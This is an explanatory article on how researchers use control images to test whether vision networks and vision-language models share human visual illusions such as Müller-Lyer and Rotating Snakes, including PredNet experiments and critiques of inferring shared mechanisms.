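# Control Images in Tests of Whether Vision Models See Visual Illusions

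## Visual illusions and the control images used to test for them

A visual illusion is a picture or scene that looks different from how it really is. For example, two equal lines may look unequal, or a still pattern may seem to turn. Psychologists have studied illusions since the nineteenth century because the errors people make can reveal how the eye and brain produce a judgement. More recently, researchers have shown them to artificial neural networks, and several groups have reported that the networks make the same kinds of errors as people. The value of such a report depends on its control images, which closely resemble the illusion but differ from it in one chosen respect, so that researchers know in advance what a system with human-like vision should answer.

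*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi et al., 2025) defines an illusion as an image whose *actual features*, which it physically has, differ from its *apparent features*, which it appears to have. The two match in an ordinary picture. The part of the picture that people judge is the *target*, and the part that causes them to misjudge it is the *inducer*.

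Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, argues that the word "illusion" has no coherent definition, and that many so-called illusions follow from how perceptual systems work or from impoverished viewing conditions. Todorović (2020), in *What Are Visual Illusions?*, reviews such criticisms and offers a more restrictive framework. Little of this affects tests on networks, which need only a measurable gap between actual and apparent properties, such as the length of a line measured with a ruler and the length human observers report. This requirement excludes some famous pictures, such as the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal, because they have no single correct answer. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, left ambiguous and impossible figures out of a set of 25 illusions for that reason.

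### Four figures

The Müller-Lyer figure, which dates from 1889, has two straight lines of equal length. Short fins at the ends of one line fold back over it to form arrowheads. The fins at the ends of the other line point outwards, like the tail of an arrow. The line with the tails looks longer. The two lines are the targets and the fins are the inducers.

The Ebbinghaus figure has two target circles of the same size, one surrounded by small circles and the other by large ones. The target surrounded by small circles looks bigger.

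The checker shadow is an illusion of brightness. Adelson (1995) drew a checkerboard on which a cylinder casts a soft shadow. A dark square outside the shadow is labelled A, and a light square inside it is labelled B. They are the same shade of grey on the page, yet A looks much darker. According to the Perceptual Science Group @ MIT, the visual system tries to work out how light or dark a surface is painted, and the amount of light coming off the surface is a poor guide to that. A square that is lighter than its neighbours is probably a light square, and a change in brightness with a blurred edge is probably a shadow. The neighbouring squares and the shadow are therefore the inducers. On this account the visual system is working well, and the judgement is wrong only as a measure of the light coming off the squares.

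Rotating Snakes, which the psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka made in 2003, is a motion illusion. It shows several disks, each built from rings of small segments in a repeating order of black, blue, white and yellow. Nothing moves, but each disk seems to rotate steadily in the direction from black to blue to white to yellow (Kitaoka, 2015, *Color-dependent motion illusions in stationary images*). The inducer is the order of the segments rather than a separate part of the picture.

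That makes the figure easy to vary. The vision scientist Bach has a web page, *“Rotating Snakes” with luminance control*, where visitors can rearrange a simplified version. Reversing the order of the segments reverses the apparent rotation. Making the order symmetric (black, blue, yellow, white, then back again) stops the rotation, although a slight shimmer remains. The disks still seem to turn when greys of about the same luminance replace the colours. Researchers made such comparisons before the work on networks. Kuriki, Ashida and colleagues (2008) scanned people's brains while they looked at Rotating Snakes and at a control that does not seem to move.

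### Vision networks and vision-language models

This research tests two kinds of system. A *vision network* takes images or video and returns labels, images or predicted video frames, without using language. PredNet, for example, learns to predict the next frame of a video. In *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) tested whether PredNet treats Rotating Snakes, a still picture, as moving. They fed it the picture twenty times in a row, as if it were a video, and had it predict what came next. They then ran an optical-flow algorithm on the predictions to estimate how far each point had shifted between two frames.

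A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes an image and a written question and answers in words. In the usual design, described in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small adapter converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model produces the answer. Some recent models, including Gemma 4 12B, have no separate encoder, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026). VLMs are convenient for researchers because anyone can put a question to them. Earlier work had to analyse a network's internal activity separately for each illusion, as *IllusionVQA* (Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues, 2024) points out.

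Researchers cannot rely on asking either system what it experiences. A vision network has no words, so they must measure something else, such as optical flow. A VLM can answer, but its answers are weak evidence of experience, for two reasons given in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Its training text is full of human descriptions of experience, which it can reproduce whether or not they have any link to its own state. It can also play a character that claims an inner life as easily as one that denies it. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced language models' stock denials to a small set of example dialogues from late in their training, and concludes that these denials are no more admissible as evidence than trained affirmations. The absence of a report is also hard to interpret. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an artificially induced "pain" state changed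 a model's behaviour, but the model's reports of that state hardly exceeded those from matched controls.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, declines to argue about subjective experience, and the experiments do not depend on that question. They can establish whether a system's output changes when the inducers change, and whether it changes in the same way as people's judgements.

### Other sources of an illusory answer

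Suppose a model is shown the Müller-Lyer figure and answers that the line with outward-pointing fins is longer. The fins may have misled it, as they do people, but at least four other things could have produced the same answer.

One is *recall*, which means answering from knowledge of a famous figure instead of from the picture. In an example from Shinozaki and colleagues, a model that has learnt that a circle looks larger among smaller circles can give the human answer to the Ebbinghaus figure without comparing the circles. Researchers can test for recall with a *lookalike image*, which resembles a famous illusion but in which things are as they look, such as a Müller-Lyer figure whose lines plainly differ in length. Ullman calls these images illusion-illusions, and Shinozaki and colleagues call them fake illusions. Recall is mainly a worry with VLMs, since a network trained only to predict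 video has never processed a written account of what people see.

A *default answer* is one that a model tends to give regardless of the picture, such as "same" or "top". If the line with the tails happens to be at the top, a model that always answers "top" will appear to see the illusion. A *reversed-inducer image* controls for this by swapping the arrowheads and tails, so that the other line should look longer. A model that always answers "top" then gives the illusory answer to one version and the opposite answer to the other. Watanabe uses this to build a measure of direction on which a constant preference scores no better than chance. Reversal does not help with 12 of Watanabe's 25 illusions, which have yes-or-no questions, because the reversed form has the same expected answer as the original. For these, a model that always answers "yes" can be detected only with an image where people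 would answer "no".

A third possibility is that the model cannot resolve the property being tested. If it cannot tell one length from another, its answer must rest on something else, perhaps a guess or the overall extent of the figure with the fins included. A *real-difference check* is a control image with a true physical difference. Watanabe used differences of 10 per cent in the length of a line, the size of a disk or the lightness of a grey. Passing the check shows that the model can use such a difference when there is one. Failing it is harder to interpret, because the model may have the information but not use it. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* that the intermediate layers of VLMs often contain the needed visual information even when it has little effect on the answer.

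Lastly, the effect may be an artefact of the measurement. An optical-flow algorithm might find motion between any two slightly blurred predictions. A comparison of a network's internal activity in two regions of an image might reflect only the shape of the regions. The basic safeguard is a *no-illusion control*, an image matched to the illusion but with the inducers removed or neutralised, so that people see no illusion. Examples are the Ebbinghaus circles without their neighbours and Rotating Snakes in its symmetric order. If the measurement gives the same result on the control, the inducers did not cause it. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026) also measured internal activity for random pixels in regions of the same shape, and in untrained networks.

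VLMs are tested by asking them questions, and the wording of a question can also create an effect. Watanabe's wording, "Even so, which line looks longer?", can lead a model to name a line regardless of how it interpreted the picture. Other questions have two right answers. Shinozaki and colleagues discuss a street scene in which several cars cover equal areas of the picture, though one is much farther away. If asked which car is largest, a model may say they are the same size, referring to the shapes in the picture, or choose the farthest one, referring to the actual vehicles.

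These controls guard against crediting a model with an illusion it does not have. They cannot reveal when a model misses an illusion that people do see, because a model that never reports illusions passes every no-illusion control. The complementary test is an *illusion-preserving variant*, a changed version of the image that still fools people and so should fool a model that works as they do. The first PredNet that Kirubeswaran and Storrs tested shows why both tests are necessary. It predicted rotation for the coloured Rotating Snakes and none for the symmetric version, just as people would report. It also predicted no rotation for the grey version, which people do see turning, so the network would have looked human-like if the symmetric image had been the only control.

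Whether an image counts as an illusion or a control depends on what people see, so researchers need to test it on people. Kitaoka notes that grey versions of another figure, Rotating Red Disks, have little or no effect. Even in Rotating Snakes, the strength and direction of the effect depend on the greys used. Atala-Gérard and Bach (2017), in *Rotating Snakes Illusion*, had observers adjust a real rotation until the wheel looked still, and found a marked illusion when the dark grey was between 0 and 25 per cent luminance and the light grey between 20 and 75. Bach reports that with greys of 70 and 95 per cent, many people see a weak rotation in the opposite direction. Static drawings need testing too. Shinozaki and colleagues showed their images to 52 people and removed their version of the Ponzo illusion, another figure in which equal lines should look unequal, because only 28.9 per cent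 saw any difference between the lines.

### One figure shown to four observers

Ullman describes four hypothetical patterns of answers to compare with a real model's. A model could answer as humans do, treat lookalikes as the famous illusion, report only what is physically there, or give the same answer regardless of the picture. The table applies these patterns to the Müller-Lyer figure, always with the question "Which line looks longer: top, bottom or same?"

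| | Illusion | Lookalike image | No-illusion control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top line | `>──────────<` | `>──────<` | `──────────` |
| Bottom line | `<──────────>` | `<────────────────>` | `──────────` |
| Actual lengths | equal | bottom longer | equal |
| Human-like observer | top | bottom | same |
| Recalling observer | top | top | same |
| Physically accurate observer | same | bottom | same |
| Observer that always answers "top" | top | top | top |

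Three of the four observers answer "top" to the illusion, so a researcher who showed only that image could not tell which of them had answered. An answer of "same" would be no more informative. It could come from a physically accurate system, such as a VLM that can crop the picture and draw guide lines on it, as in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (Wang and Wang, 2026). It could also come from a system that answers "same" by default, or from a recalling system that repeats the textbook fact that the lines are equal and leaves out how they look. With all three images, the four observers' rows of answers differ.

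The observers' answers differ partly because the longer line in this lookalike is the one with the arrowheads, which the famous illusion makes look shorter. If the line with the tails had been longer, every observer in the table would have answered "top". Ullman's own example has this weakness. One fixed answer would count as right on the illusion, the lookalike and the control, and the opposite answer would count as wrong on all three, so a model that always gives the same answer can be detected only by its average score of about one half over many figures. Shinozaki and colleagues also draw their lookalikes with the true difference in the direction of the illusion, but they ask both how each image appears and how it actually is. A model that is recalling the illusion can then answer the first question correctly and still be detected when it answers the second by saying that the targets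 are equal.

These three images still can't distinguish a physically accurate observer from a system that detects only large differences in length, because both would answer "same", "bottom" and "same". Adding an image of two plain lines that differ in length by a tenth would distinguish them.

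## What a shared illusion would show about a shared mechanism

Suppose a model's answer to the Müller-Lyer figure really does depend on the fins, and the controls have ruled out recall, a default answer and an artefact of measurement. Many researchers would like to conclude that the model sees the figure in something like the way people do. That conclusion rests on an argument with two premises:

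1. Illusions reveal how a visual system works.
2. The model makes the same errors as people.
3. Therefore the model works in a similar way.

Ullman gives the case for treating a shared illusion as evidence of a shared mechanism. Failures of perception can be more diagnostic than successes, just as a programmer can learn more from an error message than from a passed check. And if a system could have learned many different algorithms but still makes the human error, it may have learned an algorithm like the human one.

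Almost any competent system will say that a 10-centimetre line is longer than a 5-centimetre one, so the correct answer hardly separates human-like systems from others. An illusory answer is stronger evidence of a human-like system the less often other kinds of system would give it. If a human-like model would give it 90 per cent of the time and other models 45 per cent, the answer doubles the odds that the model is human-like, but if the others would also give it 90 per cent of the time, the odds do not change. Most objections to inferring a shared mechanism from a shared illusion are reasons to think that other models would often give the illusory answer too.

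### Errors that follow from good guesses

Different mechanisms can make the same error if the error is a by-product of accurate estimation. The best-developed example is motion perception. People judge a faint striped pattern to be moving more slowly than a high-contrast one moving at the same speed, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. They also misjudge the direction of a thin rhombus moving horizontally, which seems to move diagonally if it is faint but horizontally if its contrast is high. A fat rhombus seems to move horizontally at either contrast.

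Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, derived all of these errors from two assumptions: that local measurements of an image are noisy, and that slow motion is more common than fast motion. Their model is an *ideal observer*, a calculation of the best estimate that the evidence allows. It uses Bayes' rule to multiply the prior probability of each velocity by the probability of the measurements given that velocity, and then picks the most probable one. For a pattern moving along a single line, their equation reduces to:

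estimated speed = true speed × *S* / (*S* + *k*)

Here *S* is the sum of the squared brightness gradients in the pattern, which grows with contrast, and *k* is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior over velocities. If *S* is nine times *k*, the estimate is 90 per cent of the true speed. Halving the contrast halves every gradient, which divides *S* by four and lowers the estimate to 69 per cent. The calculation is still correct, but the evidence is weaker, so the expectation of slow motion has more influence on the estimate.

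The rhombus illusion has a similar explanation. A small section of a moving edge reveals only the motion at right angles to that edge. The edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so measurements along them leave the overall velocity uncertain, and a slow diagonal motion fits them almost as well as the faster horizontal one. At low contrast, the model's prior for slow motion shifts its estimate toward the diagonal. The edges of a fat rhombus differ more in direction, so they determine the velocity more precisely. The model's only free parameter is the ratio of the noise to the spread of the prior. Weiss and colleagues varied it over two orders of magnitude, and no setting made the model more accurate for thin rhombuses than for fat ones.

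They write that their model "does not specify a particular implementation". Neurons could carry out the calculation, and so could a computer program that contains nothing like a neuron. A network trained on natural video might therefore acquire human motion illusions because it faces the same estimation problem, even if its internal steps differ from the brain's. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about networks trained on photographs. Brains and networks both have to extract information from limited and ambiguous input, and training on real-world images may favour the same shortcuts.

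*Illusions, perception and Bayes* (Geisler and Kersten, 2002), a commentary on the motion model, calls the model's prior an educated guess and recommends measuring the real distribution in natural scenes. The fit to human data is also imperfect. People's judgements of relative speed depend almost entirely on the ratio of the two contrasts, and the model matches this only with an added stage that converts physical contrast into perceived contrast.

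Sharing an error that no sensible estimator makes would be better evidence of a shared mechanism, but such errors are hard to identify. Geisler and Kersten note that the motion illusions had seemed to be quirks of an imprecise neural mechanism until the Bayesian analysis.

Whether a shared illusion shows that a network "works in a similar way" therefore depends on what that phrase means. In *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) distinguish *functional* models, which capture a system's behaviour, from *mechanistic* models, which also reproduce how the system generates that behaviour. A shared illusion can support a functional claim, for example that a network is also biased towards slow motion, but a mechanistic claim needs more evidence.

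### Simpler routes to the same error

Some illusions require only a simple mechanism. A grey patch on a black background looks lighter than the same grey on white. A filter can reproduce this effect by taking the brightness at each point and subtracting half the average brightness around it. For a patch of brightness 50, the output is 40 if the surroundings have a brightness of 20, and 10 if they have a brightness of 80. The filter contains no model of objects, surfaces or light. Models that combine filters of several sizes and orientations, such as FLODOG, predict many other brightness illusions. Convolutional networks, a common type of vision network, also consist largely of filters, although they learn theirs from data. If such a network shows a brightness illusion, it may have a real similarity to human vision, since the retina also exaggerates contrast at edges, but this similarity is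 much smaller than a shared way of interpreting scenes.

Training can also teach a network the error directly. Yang and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Kubota and colleagues trained convolutional networks to reproduce people's judgements of illusions. The networks came close to the human answers and sometimes exaggerated the effect. Because they were trained to make the human error, their making it is little evidence of how they would otherwise process a picture. The same problem arises when a VLM recalls a famous figure, though nobody intended to teach it the error. Ullman's argument holds only if the system could have learned something else, which is doubtful when the answer was in the training data.

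### Which human errors a model should share

The first premise, that illusions reveal how vision works, is disputed. Lonnqvist and colleagues argue that for most illusions, nobody knows why people see them or whether they reflect something essential to vision or an incidental flaw. They compare illusions with *crowding*, the difficulty of recognising an object when others are close to it. Because objects seldom appear alone, the researchers would reject any model of human object recognition that showed no crowding, but they see no comparable reason to reject a model that does not reproduce a particular illusion.

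The results from networks did not form a clear pattern either. In the reviewed studies, small networks showed several classic illusions, including White's illusion, in which equal greys look different among black and white stripes. The same networks did not show the gradient illusion as people do. More advanced networks showed the gradient illusion but showed the others weakly or not at all.

The strength of an illusion also varies widely from person to person, some people do not experience certain illusions at all, and susceptibility to one illusion only weakly predicts susceptibility to another, even a similar one. These differences bear on explanations that attribute several illusions to one mechanism, such as the motion model. Weiss and colleagues predicted that if each observer has one fixed ratio of noise to prior, people who greatly underestimate the speed of faint patterns should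 also make larger errors of direction. The weak correlations that Lonnqvist and colleagues report are not for that pair of illusions, but they make a single cause for illusions in general unlikely.

Lonnqvist and colleagues accept that researchers can avoid part of the problem by modelling one illusion at a time. People's answers to that illusion then form a range, and a model whose answer differs from the average may still resemble some of them.

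### Measuring the size of an illusion

A model that guesses "top" or "bottom" on a single question has a 50% chance of agreeing with people. It is less likely to match the size of their error by chance. Psychologists measure that size by finding the real difference that cancels the illusion.

In a Müller-Lyer experiment, for example, an observer might see a 100 mm line with tails and adjust a line with arrowheads until the two look equal. Suppose four attempts end at 118, 124, 121 and 117 mm. The average, 120 mm, is the *point of subjective equality*, the length at which the two lines look the same. The illusion then measures 20 mm, or 20 per cent. The observer should repeat the task with the fins (the tails and arrowheads) removed. If the average is now 101 mm, 1 mm of the error comes from how this observer sets lines in general, and the other 19 mm comes from the fins.

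Most models cannot adjust a line, so researchers can instead show a series of fixed lengths and find the one at which the model chooses each line equally often. This length is the point of subjective equality. A model that always answers "top" has no such point. A model whose point is 103 mm errs in the human direction, but by much less than this observer.

Researchers can also compare how the error changes with the figure. As the fins of the Müller-Lyer figure swing towards a right angle with the line, the arrowheads and tails become the same shape, so any effect of their direction must shrink to zero. If a model responds to the fins, its error should change with their angle as people's error does. A model that recalls the illusion might give the famous answer until the figure no longer resembles the textbook drawing, then stop abruptly. The rhombus allows a similar test, because contrast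 changes the apparent direction of the thin shape much more than that of the fat one.

The agreement should also hold across illusion-preserving variants, such as the grey Rotating Snakes on which PredNet failed.

A model that matched people in the illusion's direction, size, dependence on the figure and behaviour across variants would have passed a demanding test, but it might still use a different mechanism. The ideal observer for motion, for example, reproduces much of the human pattern without specifying how the computation is implemented. To decide between mechanisms that produce the same pattern, researchers have to examine or alter the model's internal processing.

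### Persistence after learning the truth

Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines knows that they are equal and still sees one as longer. Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?*, used such cases to argue that early vision is *cognitively impenetrable*, meaning that beliefs and goals cannot change how it works. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception*, reviewed experiments that seemed to show beliefs or desires altering what people see. They argued that none had established such an effect, in part because many could have changed people's judgements or reports rather than perception. Other researchers dispute this. Impenetrability is compatible with the Bayesian explanation of illusions, because an expectation of slow motion can be part of the visual system and remain unaffected by what a person learns about one picture.

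The persistence of an illusion is informative in people because they can separately report what they know and what they see. It is weaker evidence in a model. A vision network cannot be told that the lines are equal, so its output persists trivially. In a VLM of the usual design, the image encoder receives the picture but not the question, so telling the model the truth cannot change the encoder's output for any picture, whether or not it shows an illusion.

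The language model does receive the statement, but its answer is ambiguous. It may keep answering that one line looks longer because its training text describes people still seeing the illusion after measuring the lines. If its answer changes, it may just be following the user's statement. To test for this, researchers would also have to make the same statement about pictures for which it is false.

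### General critiques and replies

The same difficulty arises in broader comparisons of human and machine vision. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) advise researchers to isolate the property under study, test both systems under equivalent conditions, and check whether a finding generalises. They also warn against reading human processes into a machine, and against assuming that a mechanism sufficient for a task is the one people use.

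Their example of the last mistake is Rotating Snakes. PredNet reproduces the illusion, but people need small eye movements or blinks to see it, and PredNet has neither. Their conclusion that the mechanisms must differ is convincing for the process as a whole, though some later stage could still be similar.

In one of their own experiments, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image-classification network, to distinguish pictures with a closed outline from pictures in which the main outline had a gap. It scored 99.95 per cent on new pictures of the same kind, while people scored about 88 per cent. But when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, its accuracy fell almost to chance in several cases. The high score was therefore not good evidence that the network followed the outline around, as people are thought to do.

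Funke and colleagues then trained BagNet-33, a network that can use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels and so cannot follow an outline across the picture. It still reached nearly 90 per cent, mainly by detecting the loose end of a short line, which in these pictures indicated an open outline. ResNet-50 did not seem to depend on that cue, because it did well on a set of variants that BagNet-33 failed. The variants thus distinguished two networks that both did well on the original task. Funke and colleagues also caution that failing on a variant does not prove that a system lacks the underlying ability.

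In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) criticise benchmarks that rank networks by how well they predict human behaviour or brain activity. One system can predict another without sharing its mechanism, as a digital clock can perfectly predict a mechanical one. Networks can also rely on cues that people would never use. In one experiment the paper describes, networks learned to classify photographs by a single added pixel that matched the category. The paper calls for controlled experiments, which change one property of the images at a time, and "severe" tests, which a model is very likely to fail if the claim about it is false. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) similarly holds that data that agree with a claim support it only if the method could have exposed the claim as false.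 Showing a VLM only the famous version of an illusion does not meet this standard, because a model that merely recalled the illusion would pass.

Several replies defended networks as models of vision. Schrimpf, who helped develop the Brain-Score benchmark, and his co-authors objected that Bowers and colleagues had produced no alternative. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) replied that networks develop quickly and often later succeed where they now fail. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, were less optimistic about growth alone. They found that as networks became larger and more accurate, their strategies matched those of humans less well.

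On illusions in particular, Bowers and colleagues are more favourable than Lonnqvist and colleagues. They regard illusions as central to theories of vision because they show how the visual system combines features such as colour, shape and lightness. They also point out that models can rank differently on illusions and benchmarks. PredNet captures several psychological findings better than standard networks do, yet it ranked 177th of 216 models on Brain-Score. They considered the evidence for illusions in PredNet preliminary, and noted that researchers had not tested networks on most illusions.

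The strongest example for using illusions as tests came from a commentary on Bowers and colleagues (2023) by Anderson, Storrs and Fleming. They agreed that benchmarks give little insight, but argued that networks can help explain how a visual system learns about the world from images. Storrs and colleagues had earlier compared networks on illusions of gloss, in which people misjudge how shiny a surface is. Networks that learned without labels made human-like errors, while networks trained with labels did not. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues accept this as a good result from controlled experiments in their reply to the commentaries, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, though they call such successes exceptions. The illusion was useful because it separated two ways of learning. The result supports the idea that people may also learn about gloss without labels, but leaves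 open whether their brains process a shiny surface in the same steps as the network.

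## Motion illusions in networks trained on video

In the gloss experiments, whether a network made human-like errors depended on how it had learned. Some researchers have proposed that the same is true of motion. According to *predictive coding*, a theory of the brain, the cortex constantly predicts its input and learns by reducing the errors in its predictions. Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021), in *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, use this theory to explain why some still pictures seem to move. They propose that when a picture contains patterns that usually go with motion, the brain predicts motion, and people see the prediction instead of the picture.

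Lotter, Kreiman and Cox designed PredNet on the same principles, so it can be used to test this explanation. If learning to predict video is enough to cause the illusion, PredNet should predict motion in the pictures that people see moving and in no others. PredNet also cannot rely on recall, as a VLM can when asked about Rotating Snakes.

### How PredNet predicts a frame

PredNet has four layers, which all repeat the same steps for every frame of a video. In each layer, units with a memory of earlier frames predict the layer's next input. The layer subtracts this prediction from the actual input and passes only the error up to the next layer. If the lowest layer predicts a brightness of 0.6 for a pixel and the next frame has 0.7, the layer above receives information about the error of 0.1, not the brightness itself. That layer predicts its own input at half the resolution and sends information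 back down to improve the predictions below. Training adjusts the connections to reduce the error. The videos need no labels, because the next frame shows how good each prediction was.

Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, trained PredNet on about 530,000 frames from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. They then tested it on still pictures, using a method that Kirubeswaran and Storrs later followed. The network received 20 copies of a picture, predicted the 21st frame, and used that prediction as input to predict the 22nd. The correct prediction for a still picture is another copy, so any displacement between the two predicted frames is an error. The researchers estimated this displacement using optical flow and converted it into a speed of rotation around the centre of the figure.

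The researchers first checked that this method could detect real rotation, using video of a propeller turning at 15 revolutions a minute, or 3 degrees per frame. After about 40,000 training frames, the network predicted rotation in the correct direction for both a clockwise and an anticlockwise propeller, but the anticlockwise prediction was stronger. When the researchers mirrored the test video, the clockwise prediction became the stronger one, and training on mirrored footage did not change the pattern. The imbalance probably came from a slight asymmetry in the propeller's shape, rather than from a bias in the network towards one direction.

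### Rotation in a still picture

The network needed much longer training for Rotating Snakes, and predicted rotation in the direction people see only after about 400,000 frames. Between 100,000 and 300,000 frames, the calculation also gave a speed of rotation, but this seems to have been an artefact. Large areas of the predicted image were drifting in a single direction, by different amounts in different places, and averaging made this drift look like rotation.

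The no-illusion control had the same shapes and colours in a different order. For this image, the trained network predicted only small displacements that did not add up to a rotation. Watanabe and colleagues also used a picture of four rings, some of which people see turning clockwise and others anticlockwise. PredNet predicted the direction people see for every ring, so it was not producing the same rotation for any ringed pattern. The predicted displacements averaged 0.081 pixels for this picture and 0.013 pixels for its control.

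Watanabe and colleagues took the result as support for predictive coding as one basis of motion illusions, but they noted some differences from human vision. The ring a person is attending to does not seem to turn, so people are very unlikely to see all four turning at once, whereas PredNet predicted that all four would turn. The speed people see also changes from moment to moment. And PredNet lacks the difference between sharp central vision and coarse peripheral vision, where the illusion is strongest in people.

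The training video also had a fault that made it play the same two frames in a row, according to the data page for the shared networks, *Sample Weight Models for Predictive Coding Deep Neural Network*. This fault does not explain the illusion, because Kirubeswaran and Storrs replicated the result with a newer network that the original group had trained on corrected footage.

### Variants of the figure

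Kirubeswaran and Storrs tested whether this network also resembled people on related figures. It predicted no rotation for the grey snakes, but strong rotation in the direction people report for a coloured form of the Fraser-Wilcox illusion. That illusion dates from 1979 and uses smooth, repeating gradients in place of separate segments.

Their second experiment tested pairs of segments from the snakes. Several explanations of the illusion start from delays in the visual system. If the brain processes one segment sooner than its neighbour, the pair produces a signal like that of movement from the first position to the second. In their simplest form, these explanations imply that some pairs should seem to move against the overall rotation, but Conway and colleagues found in 2005 that people see faint motion in the same direction for every pair. Kirubeswaran and Storrs gave PredNet single pairs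 of bars on a grey background. It predicted reliable motion for three of the four coloured pairs and two of the four grey ones, always in the direction people see.

The network matches human perception less closely than this agreement suggests. Conway's observers looked at patterns of repeated pairs, but the network predicted motion in single pairs, which look still to people viewing them casually. It also predicted motion for parts of the grey figure but no rotation for the whole, whereas people see a strong illusion in the whole figure and a faint one in the parts.

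The third experiment tested for delays inside the network. In macaques, motion-sensitive neurons respond to some segments sooner than to others, depending on contrast, and these delays can predict the direction of the illusion. Kirubeswaran and Storrs showed PredNet ten blank frames followed by ten frames containing a white, blue or light grey bar, and recorded the activity of its first layer. The activity changed as soon as the bar appeared, whatever its colour. This differs from the macaque recordings, but the test could not have detected a delay of less than 33 milliseconds, because PredNet updates once per frame and its training video ran at 30 frames per second. The responses to blue and white bars did develop differently over time, so a subtler difference in timing might still contribute.

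The fourth experiment used single bars that shade from one colour to another. Von Grünau, Saikali and Faubert (1995), in *Processing Speed in the Motion-Induction Effect*, found that people see motion in a bar that shades from dark to light, and suggested that the visual system processes bright and dark areas at different speeds. Kirubeswaran and Storrs report that the direction people see does not depend on the background, but they describe that direction as towards the brighter end in one passage and towards the darker end in others.

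A bar that shades from blue to black has more contrast at its blue end on a black background and at its black end on a blue background. PredNet predicted motion towards the end with more contrast, so its direction reversed when the background changed. If people see the same direction on both backgrounds, whichever direction that is, PredNet's prediction must be opposite to what they see on one of them. It is less certain that people all see the same direction. Kitaoka's exhibition page *"Illusions and delusions" in the Barn, Leinroden, Germany* notes that some observers of the original Fraser-Wilcox figure saw motion from dark to light and others saw the reverse.

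### Ten networks from new random starts

All of these results came from one trained network. Networks start with random connection strengths, so two networks with the same design and training data can learn different things. Kirubeswaran and Storrs therefore trained ten more PredNets on the same footage. They used 820,000 frames, twice as many as for the earlier network, to give the illusion time to develop.

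| Figure | People | Earlier PredNet | Ten retrained PredNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured Rotating Snakes | anticlockwise | anticlockwise | 4 anticlockwise, 1 clockwise, 5 weak or no rotation |
| Symmetric Rotating Snakes | no rotation | no rotation | no rotation in any |
| Grey Rotating Snakes | anticlockwise | no rotation | no rotation in any |
| Coloured Fraser-Wilcox figure | clockwise | clockwise | 4 clockwise, 4 anticlockwise |

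Of the five networks that predicted clear rotation for the coloured snakes, four predicted it in the direction people see. If each network's direction were random, with both directions equally likely, at least four would match people 19 per cent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the training favours the human direction. On the Fraser-Wilcox figure, the networks split evenly.

The simpler images gave no clearer pattern. Ten networks each saw four coloured pairs of bars, and 13 of these 40 tests gave reliable motion in the human direction and 9 in the opposite direction. For the grey pairs the numbers were 14 and 12. A network's predictions for the pairs also said little about its predictions for the whole figure. On the gradients, motion went towards the end with more contrast in 19 of 40 tests and away from it in 7. This was the only fairly consistent tendency, and people do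 not share it.

All of these networks passed the no-illusion control by predicting no rotation, including those that also predicted none for the coloured snakes. The grey version again showed the mismatch with human perception, and retraining showed that the original success was partly due to chance.

The networks could have predicted no rotation for the grey snakes because they had learned only from colour video. Kirubeswaran and Storrs tested this by training ten more networks on a grey version of the footage, and these also predicted no rotation.

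People also differ in the motion they see, but they agree much more about Rotating Snakes than about the figures in Fraser and Wilcox's study, where 41 per cent of participants saw no motion, saw it in the less common direction or saw it alternate. When Sinapayen and Watanabe asked 293 people to rate ten images, all the answers for Rotating Snakes fell in the top category. The ratings were relative to each person's own highest, so Rotating Snakes was everyone's strongest illusion, but not everyone necessarily saw equally strong motion. Half of the retrained PredNets predicted little or no rotation for the same figure, so variation among people does not seem to excuse the differences between networks.

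It remains unclear why PredNet predicts motion in still pictures. Kirubeswaran and Storrs suggest that the network may lose low-contrast parts of a picture sooner than high-contrast parts as it extrapolates from its own predictions. A gradient would then fade from one end, and the optical-flow algorithm would register the fading as movement, making the "motion" partly an artefact of measurement. This explanation would fit the results for gradients, but it fits the snakes less easily and does not explain why the grey version fails. Better prediction is unlikely to supply what the networks lack, because those that predicted video more accurately tended, if anything, to show less illusory motion.

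### Motion where people see none

A network that shared the human illusion would also predict no motion in ordinary pictures. In *Motion Illusion-like Patterns Extracted from Photo and Art Images* (2021), Kobayashi, Kosaka and colleagues gave a PredNet from the 2018 study 300 motion illusions, all but one by Kitaoka, and 1,200 paintings and photographs. One optical-flow algorithm measured an average displacement, in arbitrary units, of 0.71 for the illusions and between 0.035 and 0.052 for the four groups of other pictures. A second algorithm gave a smaller gap, with 0.64 for the illusions and between 0.09 and 0.24 for the rest.

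Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that PredNet could tell illusions from other images, but portraits and landscapes are not matched controls. Many of the illusions repeat a bold pattern, and PredNet may have responded to the repetition. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a large set of repeated patterns that, like the symmetric snakes, look still to people.

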